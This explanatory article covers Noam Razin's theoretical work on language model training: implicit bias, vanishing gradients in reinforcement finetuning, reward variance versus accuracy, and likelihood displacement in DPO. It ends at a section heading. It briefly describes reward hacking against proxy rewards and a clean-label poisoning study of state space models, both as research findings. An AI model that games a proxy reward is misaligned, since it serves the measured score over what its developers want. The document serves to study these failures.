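# Noam Razin on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models and unintentional unalignment

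## Who is Noam Razin, and what does his work try to explain?

Noam Razin is a machine learning theorist who studies how gradient-based training changes a neural network. In recent years he has worked mainly on language models, particularly the stage in which developers adjust a model to human preferences. In most of this work, he asks why training on correct signals can give a poor result. Even when the examples carry the right labels, or the score ranks every pair of answers in the right order, the model may improve very slowly, fail on new inputs, or come out worse than it went in. Razin looks for the cause in the training process rather than in the data, since the same data can lead to quite different models depending on where training starts and how it proceeds.

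According to his curriculum vitae, Noam Razin received a degree in computer science from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018 and did his doctorate under Nadav Cohen at Tel Aviv University from 2019 to 2024. In 2023 he interned at Apple Machine Learning Research, where he worked on optimization pitfalls in the reinforcement finetuning of language models. Since 2024 he has been a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research group at Princeton University, hosted by Sanjeev Arora. Razin wrote on his homepage that he was on the academic and industry job market for 2025/26, and in May 2026 the page still listed his Princeton position.

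Razin's public statements on alignment come from his talks. In the abstract for *Fundamentals of Aligning General-Purpose AI*, a talk at the Technion in January 2026, he called aligning general-purpose models with human preferences "a central challenge" and wrote that his results bear on both efficiency and "safety risks that may arise in the alignment process". He ended the slides for *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, a talk he gave at EPFL in Lausanne in September 2025, by saying that limited understanding of the training methods can cause inefficient training and safety concerns. He added that mistakes are costly at the scale of current models, and that theory, "mathematical or empirical", may be necessary for reliable deployment. The safety concern in both talks is that a method developers use to make a model safer can make it less safe.

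### How developers train a language model on preferences

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It first turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. For every token $v$ in its vocabulary it also stores a vector $W_v$, the token's unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

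$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = \frac{\exp \langle W_v, h \rangle}{\sum_{u} \exp \langle W_u, h \rangle}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response that the model has already written, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers that of at least one other. The probability of a whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. When researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, they call it a policy.

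After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually apply supervised finetuning (SFT). They collect prompts with desired responses and minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of those responses. SFT is limited because, as Razin puts it in the EPFL slides, human preferences are hard to formalize through labels. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one, so developers also collect preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. The theory assumes that these choices reflect an unknown ground truth reward, a score that captures what people really want.

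Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. In the first, developers train a reward model $r$, which gives any response a numerical score and so stands in for human judgement. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

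$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The resulting reward model is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the ground truth reward. Researchers usually measure its quality by accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth reward.

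In the second step developers train the policy to score highly on the proxy without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those responses, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is included because the proxy is least reliable on responses unlike any in its training data. If the policy shifts toward such responses, the proxy reward may rise while the ground truth reward falls, which is called reward hacking.

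Expected reward depends on $\theta$ through the responses that the policy happens to sample, so its gradient needs a detour. Policy gradient methods, among them PPO, RLOO and GRPO, rest on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In practice, the program samples a few responses, scores them, typically subtracts something like their average score, and pushes each response's log probability up or down according to what remains. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, so the first three get a push of $-1$ and the fourth a push of $+3$. If all four had scored 2, there would be no push. Razin's results on vanishing gradients and reward variance build on this. The samples are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained and not from a fixed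 dataset.

RLHF is expensive and can be unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model by way of a short calculation. The RLHF objective above has an exact optimum, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

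$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that contains nothing but probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

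The calculation also shows that a language model is an implicit reward model whose score is a log probability ratio. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from the hidden embedding.

The reference policy stays frozen, so training can lower the DPO loss on any one pair only by widening the gap $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. The gap can widen because the preferred response becomes more likely, because the dispreferred one becomes less likely, or because both become less likely but the dispreferred one falls faster. Razin calls this last case likelihood displacement. The same increase in the gap lowers the loss by the same amount in all three cases.

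### What training picks when the data leave a choice

Situations like this one are common in deep learning. A network usually has far more parameters than training examples, and countless settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them work on new data. Gradient descent tends to find settings that generalize, even when nothing in the training explicitly favors them. This tendency is called its implicit bias, or implicit regularization.

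Linear regression is the clearest example. Suppose one training example requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ can only move along the direction $(1,2)$, because every gradient of the squared error is a multiple of that vector, so it stops at $(1,2)$. That is the solution closest to zero, meaning the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Many theorists hoped that neural networks behave similarly, with some other norm in place of the Euclidean one. Explaining generalization would then reduce to finding the right norm.

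Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested that hope on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers from the visible ones. The task has a sensible answer if the full matrix has low rank, meaning that few of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions) are nonzero. In matrix factorization, the unknown matrix is written as a product $W = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$, and the factors are trained by gradient descent. This is a neural network of depth $L$ without its non-linear parts. Gunasekar and colleagues had observed in 2017 that for $L = 2$, with small steps and a start near zero, the method tends to find low-rank matrices. They conjectured that it minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues conjectured in 2019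 that, at any depth of two or more, no norm could explain which matrix the method finds.

Razin and Cohen settled the matter with a 2-by-2 matrix. Three entries are visible and the fourth, $a$, is missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any value of $a$ fits. The nuclear norm is smallest at $a = 0$, and for every other norm, near-minimal solutions also keep $a$ within a bounded range. All these matrices have rank 2, but as $a$ grows, the second singular value shrinks and the matrix gets closer to one of rank 1. Effective rank, a continuous version of rank that reflects how evenly the singular values share their total, therefore falls, so minimizing it favors large $a$.

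| Missing entry $a$ | Nuclear norm | Second singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 0.01 | 1.001 |

The example separates the two explanations because $a$ must go to infinity for the rank to fall, but must stay bounded for a norm to stay small.

To find out which of these happens, Razin and Cohen analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each factor follows the differential equation $\dot W_l = -\partial \phi / \partial W_l$, where $\phi$ is the loss as a function of the factors. They assumed a balanced start, $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$, which small random starts satisfy approximately. Under these conditions, every singular value $\sigma$ of the product moves at a speed proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/L}$. For $L \geq 2$ the exponent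 is at least 1, so a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and cannot reach it in finite time. The determinant of $W$ is, up to its sign, the product of the singular values, so it cannot reach zero in finite time either and therefore cannot change sign.

Every matrix that fits the three visible entries has determinant $a \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$. With a symmetric random start, the determinant is positive at least half the time and then stays positive, so training can approach an exact solution but never reach one. A positive determinant means $w_{11} w_{22} > w_{12} w_{21}$. As the loss falls, $w_{12} w_{21}$ tends to 1 and $w_{22}$ tends to 0, so $w_{11}$ must grow without limit. For example, when $w_{12} = w_{21} = 1$ and $w_{22} = 0.01$, $w_{11}$ must exceed 100. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, and the effective rank falls towards 1.

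This result is stronger than the conjecture of Arora and colleagues, which would have allowed a different counterexample for each norm. One set of observations rules out all norms at once, and the norms diverge rather than just missing their minimum. The construction also works under small perturbations and for larger matrices. But it is a counterexample, and it covers only initializations with a positive determinant. When the determinant starts out negative, it can reach $-1$, and the argument does not show that $a$ diverges. The theorem rules out a general explanation by norms. Razin and Cohen offered experiments to support the claim that rank is the better description, which they called a "potentially more useful interpretation".

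Later papers strengthened that claim. In *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (2021), Razin, Maman and Cohen moved from matrices to tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), whose factorizations correspond to a certain kind of non-linear network. They proved that, under certain conditions, training searches greedily for solutions of low tensor rank. A 2022 sequel studied hierarchical tensor factorization and deep convolutional networks, and Razin's 2024 thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, took rank as its unifying theme.

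### When correct examples spoil the bias

*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels* (Slutzky, Alexander, Razin and Cohen, 2024) showed that an implicit bias that helps generalization for most data can fail badly for other data. A structured state space model reads a sequence one step at a time, using a linear rule to update a vector called its internal state. In the paper's theory, a student model learns from sequences labeled by a teacher, a model of the same family whose state is low-dimensional, while the student's can be much larger. Many students fit the labels, but only some reproduce the teacher on new sequences. Earlier work had argued that implicit bias leads gradient descent to one that does.

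The four researchers proved that this holds for many choices of training data and fails for others. Adding certain examples to the training set distorts the implicit bias so much that the model fails to generalize. The teacher labels these examples, so every label is correct. Security researchers call this kind of attack, which spoils a model with correctly labelled examples, "clean-label poisoning", and checking the labels does not prevent it.

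This may be Razin's most literal answer to the question of how correct signals can give a poor result. It is an existence theorem in a stylized setting, and it doesn't estimate how often such examples occur by accident in ordinary data. Slutzky, Alexander and their co-authors still conclude that, because state space models are coming into wide use, researchers should work out how susceptible these models are and how to protect them.

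### The method behind the language model papers

The matrix and sequence results share a way of working that Razin has kept. He chooses a model simple enough for exact analysis, follows some quantity of interest along gradient flow, derives a prediction, and then runs experiments to see if the prediction holds where the assumptions do not. Gradient flow suits this because it makes the question of direction easy to pose. If training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$, any smooth quantity $f$ of the parameters changes at the rate

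$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\theta) = -\big\langle \nabla f(\theta), \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \big\rangle$$

The loss always falls, since for $f = \mathcal{L}$ the right-hand side is $-\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2$. Other quantities may not change as the developer hopes. For the matrix, the relevant quantity was the determinant. For DPO it is the log probability of the preferred response, and for RLHF it is the ground truth reward, which the policy gradient does not use directly.

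Real training uses finite steps, noisy samples and networks far more complicated than the ones in the theorems, so how far the method's conclusions apply in practice depends on how well the experiments support the theory.

In a 2024 paper that falls between the factorization papers and the work on language models, Razin and colleagues studied policy gradient in linear quadratic control, a classical problem of steering a linear system while keeping a cost function low. They examined how well a controller performs from initial states not seen in training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Howard Chen, Razin, Karthik Narasimhan and Danqi Chen, examines how on-policy data help a language model keep its earlier abilities while it learns new ones.

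*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the most recent of the language model papers, reflects the same outlook. Its key theme is that the effectiveness of a proxy reward depends heavily on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. On that view, one cannot evaluate a reward model in isolation, just as one could not predict the missing matrix entry from the three visible ones without knowing the sign of the determinant at the start.

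## Why can reinforcement learning stall even when the reward model is accurate?

When the likely responses to a prompt all score about the same, policy gradient barely changes the policy, whether those responses are all excellent or all useless. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, made this precise. Let $V(x)$ be the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between $-1$ and 1. Then

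$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J \cdot \mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

Here STD is the standard deviation of the reward, $L$ is the length of the response, and $J$ measures how much the model's token scores change when its parameters change (the largest norm of their Jacobian). The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient for a prompt can be almost zero even when the policy does terribly on it.

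Subtracting $V(x)$ from every reward in the policy gradient identity leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient is the average of $(r(x,y) - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For likely responses, the first factor is close to zero. A rare response may have a large first factor, but it has little weight in the average, and the softmax keeps the second factor from growing enough to compensate.

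Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward $-1$, and the policy gives the good one probability $p = 0.001$. The expected reward is $-0.998$, far below the maximum of 1. But the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the gap between the two logits (the scores that go into the softmax) is only $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.002. The gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good response is $1-p$, or about 0.999, 500 times as large. If training adjusted only this gap, in infinitely small steps, SFT would take about 8 units of time to raise the good response's probability to one half, while reinforcement learning would take about 506.

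Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts. Prompts with widely spread rewards dominate that gradient, and the others still contribute almost nothing. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation. PPO is also affected, because the same bound holds at the start of each of its iterations, and approximately afterwards as long as the policy stays close to where the iteration began.

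### Early evidence from GPT-2 and T5

Razin and colleagues expected low reward spread in two common situations, when developers want to reverse something the model already does and when the task looks unlike the pretraining text. They looked for it in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, and all such continuations score about equally badly.

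PPO changed rewards less for prompts with a low initial reward standard deviation than for other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its reward change was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under SFT. Across the datasets, PPO did worse relative to SFT where such prompts were more common.

Poor exploration could also explain the stall, since a policy that almost never samples a good response yields poor estimates of the gradient. To rule this out as the sole cause, the researchers turned three classification datasets into tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a model on several random labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the earlier ones. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward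 on those examples in reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. For linear models, they also proved that reinforcement learning needs time of order at least $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT needs time of order at most $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$.

On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or a bonus for randomness never improved on this. Running SFT first raised the reward to 0.537. Some of this gain surely comes from SFT teaching the task directly, but results from a shorter SFT phase suggest that this isn't the only reason. After SFT with 1 percent of the labeled inputs and 40 percent of the steps, PPO still reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after full SFT. The number of low-spread prompts also dropped considerably. These are early results on small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

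### What accuracy leaves out

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to RLHF, where developers choose the reward model, mostly by its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, while reward variance depends on how far apart it scores them, weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce each one. An accurate reward model can therefore still produce low reward variance.

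The first of the paper's three main theorems turns the small gradient into a minimum training time. If the policy follows gradient flow on the RLHF objective, the time until its expected reward on a prompt rises by $\Delta$ satisfies

$$t_\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average initial reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\Delta$, the weight of the KL penalty, the response length and the Jacobian. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the ground truth reward. Proving it required a new argument, because a gradient that starts small could in principle grow fast. The proof shows that low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small, which prevents this. The bound is fairly mild because of the cube root, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers any network that produces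 its tokens through a softmax, but it doesn't rule out the Jacobian growing during training, which might make the reward increase faster.

The other two theorems assume a tabular policy because their proofs must show that some training runs are fast, which is hard to do for neural networks. A tabular policy has a separate adjustable logit for every response to every prompt, so nothing it learns about one response carries over to another. All three theorems assume exact gradients.

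According to the second theorem, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks almost every pair. The inaccurate model can work well because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, so it shows that accuracy doesn't determine training speed, not that accuracy is harmful.

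For example, suppose a policy produces response A with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and C with 0.01, and the true ranking from worst to best is A, B, C.

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.01 |
| Inaccurate | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The accurate reward model barely separates A and B, the two responses the policy actually produces. If the ground truth rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.9 and 1, a tabular policy trained on the inaccurate scores at first gains ground truth reward about 90 times as fast as one trained on the accurate scores, because probability moves from A to B. Over a long enough run without a KL penalty, the accurate scores produce the better policy, since they lead to C while the inaccurate ones lead to B. The theorem is therefore about limited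 training budgets. Developers usually run policy gradient for only a few epochs, partly to avoid reward hacking.

The third theorem shows that no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. Suppose there are two good responses, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that sometimes produces the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The result reverses for a policy that sometimes produces the second response and almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same expected ground truth reward.

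### The Pythia experiments

To test this on language models, Razin and colleagues compared reward models that differed in variance and accuracy. They started from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after SFT. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human judgments. The team trained five reward models on preference pairs, varying the share of prompts whose pairs were on-policy. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO three times per reward model, for six epochs each time.

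| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

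The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the ground truth reward itself. The proxies lost this advantage with longer training, as the ground truth reward leveled off sooner under them and in some cases fell because of reward hacking.

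After one epoch, the gain in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.40$ with accuracy averaged over both kinds of responses. The average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These figures rest on only six reward models. One of the six was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects the design, and the researchers note that other sets of reward models can give a different sign. The reruns with the smaller Pythia-1B are more sobering:

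| Setting | Variance | Accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as ground truth | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicted the gain in the proxy reward, which policy gradient directly maximizes, well throughout, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. Its link to the ground truth reward was weaker in the reruns, as one would expect if a reward model can speed up training while rewarding the wrong outputs. In the third setting, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The broad pattern held in the fourth setting, which used a different ground truth reward, but that reward was also simulated.

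A second test used four public reward models on several policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest ground truth gain for Llama-3.2-1B after SFT (0.320, against 0.280 or less for the others) and the smallest for the instruction-tuned version of the same model (0.097, against 0.124 for the best). This supports the third theorem. However, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though for one of them the differences were within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest proxy gains in this RLOO test, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and never gave the largest ground truth gain.

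### Would rescaling the rewards help?

Razin and colleagues tried to counter low reward variance by rescaling the rewards, but saw no change in the trends in preliminary experiments. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, but it also enlarges the noise in the gradient estimate. Training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and when the true gradient is tiny, this noise can dominate the estimate. They suggest that rescaling could still help when combined with more samples per prompt, and that another option is to train reward models for a larger margin between responses.

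GRPO has a subtler form of rescaling built in. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts their average score and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. This helps if the variance is low only because the reward model has squeezed its scores together, since the division undoes the squeezing. Apart from the KL penalty, GRPO would therefore cancel the factor of 0.001 in the sixth reward model of the Pythia experiment. The researchers ran that experiment with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and used GRPO only to repeat the test with public reward models. The slow progress with their perfectly accurate reward model may therefore not carry over to GRPO.

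Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help when good responses are rare. If each response has a 0.001 probability of being good, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight will contain a good one. In all other groups, the scores are identical and the standard deviation is zero. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that the reward then contributes no gradient, because GRPO by convention sets every advantage to zero, and only the KL penalty remains. Consistent with this, the KL penalty dominated the updates in an experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts.

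### Outside tests and uses

This case matters most where a program checks answers as right or wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the problem. It is highest for problems the policy solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. A common response is to discard the problems with zero variance. Dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples extra prompts, drops those whose responses all score alike and trains on the rest. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this method must still generate full responses for every prompt it discards, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeping those of intermediate difficulty. *EP-GRPO* (2026), in a survey of remedies, describes another approach that keeps the prompts and draws a training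 signal from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

Discarding prompts saves computation, but it doesn't teach the policy to solve them, and it is easy to discard the wrong ones. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on 1,023 mathematics problems. An earlier study's method would discard 218 problems because they earned no reward in at least one training run, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 later attempts. The model did improve on hard problems, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Low reward variance may not fully explain the difference. Even after the researchers matched the number of correct answers, the gradients of easy problems resembled one another about 1.5 times as much as those of hard problems. The researchers regard the cause as unresolved.

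Other researchers have tried to raise the reward variance. The theorems of Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for the basic policy gradient method, that expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to select training prompts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to reward design. When a model graded medical answers on several criteria, the usual weighted average of the scores had a variance of only 0.10 within a group, lower than the variance of the score for any single category of criteria.

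*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea most directly. Its algorithm replaces the scores in each group of responses with new ones that have the largest possible variance, while keeping the average and never reversing a ranking. The new scores take at most three distinct values. In tests on Pythia with two public reward models and four runs each, the algorithm reached a higher ground truth reward than plain GRPO after the same number of steps, with ArmoRM again standing in for human judgment. GRPO already divides by the standard deviation, so a larger spread can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The algorithm also pushes most scores to the extremes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

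In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with results in Best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several finished responses. For PPO, they call accuracy only a helpful signal. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts this contrast, since they proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for Best-of-N. Malik and colleagues also found that results can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models, so the top scorer on a benchmark may be a poor choice for a given policy.

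The contrast between PPO and Best-of-N does not show up everywhere. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlations of three benchmarks with later results were low for both PPO (0.03 to 0.37) and Best-of-N (0.09 to 0.26). Low correlations fit the variance account, but they would also appear if reward models often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) favors the second explanation for reward models that write out a rationale before judging. The accuracy of these models only weakly predicted RLHF results, while a score that also checked the rationale reached a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

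## How can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO has no separate reward model, so low reward variance cannot slow it down, but DPO can make both the preferred and dispreferred responses less likely. Several groups reported this in 2024, including Pal, Tajwar, Pang and their respective colleagues. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" and asked what causes it and which responses gain the probability that the preferred one loses.

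Razin and his coauthors define displacement as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses. It is benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as an answer that means the opposite.

### One prompt and one token

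Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples, long responses, or the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked if the model would say it. After a short SFT phase, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a pair such as No (preferred) and Never (dispreferred). They did this ten times per pair with different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

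| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall of the preferred token | Benign gains | Catastrophic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
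| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings, tokens of the opposite meaning gained probability. These falls are the largest between any two training steps, not changes from start to finish. In four of the six rows, the preferred token's probability rose sharply early on, then lost part of that gain, but on average still ended above its starting value. Those four rows therefore don't meet the paper's own definition, which compares probabilities before and after training.

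The clearest case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer No over Never. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the tokens that gained the most in all eight usable runs. By step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", so the reversal was temporary. With IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, Yes also gained probability for this pair, rising by 0.50 by step 25. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that had not gone through the SFT phase, so the effect does not require SFT.

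### Why the opposite answer can gain

Suppose, for example, that the unembeddings are fixed. Each token's score is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. In one coordinate, the unembedding of No is −1, that of Never is −2 and that of Yes is +1, and the other coordinates bring their starting probabilities to 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Increasing the hidden embedding by 1 in that one coordinate lowers the score of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, which favors No over Never, but it also raises the score of Yes by 1.

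| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The DPO loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "Yes" gains the most. In general, a token loses probability whenever its score rises by less than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

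Razin and colleagues proved a general version for one prompt with one-token responses. They assume gradient flow and treat hidden embeddings as free parameters, which training can move directly instead of through the network's weights. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the current probabilities of the two tokens, the preferred token then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \pi^+ = c\Big[m - (1 - \pi^+ + \pi^-)\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y^+, y^-} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle\Big]$$

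Here $c$ is positive and $m$ is never negative, so only the other two terms can cause displacement. One is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar unembeddings. The other is large when likely tokens outside the pair lie in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. A second theorem shows that, among tokens outside the pair, those that lie furthest in this direction gain the most log probability.

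This direction may be nearly perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Since directions in the unembedding space often correspond to meaning, training can favor tokens that are unrelated to the preferred one or opposite in meaning.

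The preferred answer can become less likely only if training changes the hidden embedding. If training adjusts only the unembeddings, DPO raises the score of "No", lowers that of "Never" and leaves all other scores unchanged. The team also proved that "No" cannot lose probability in that case.

### From the theorem to the CHES score

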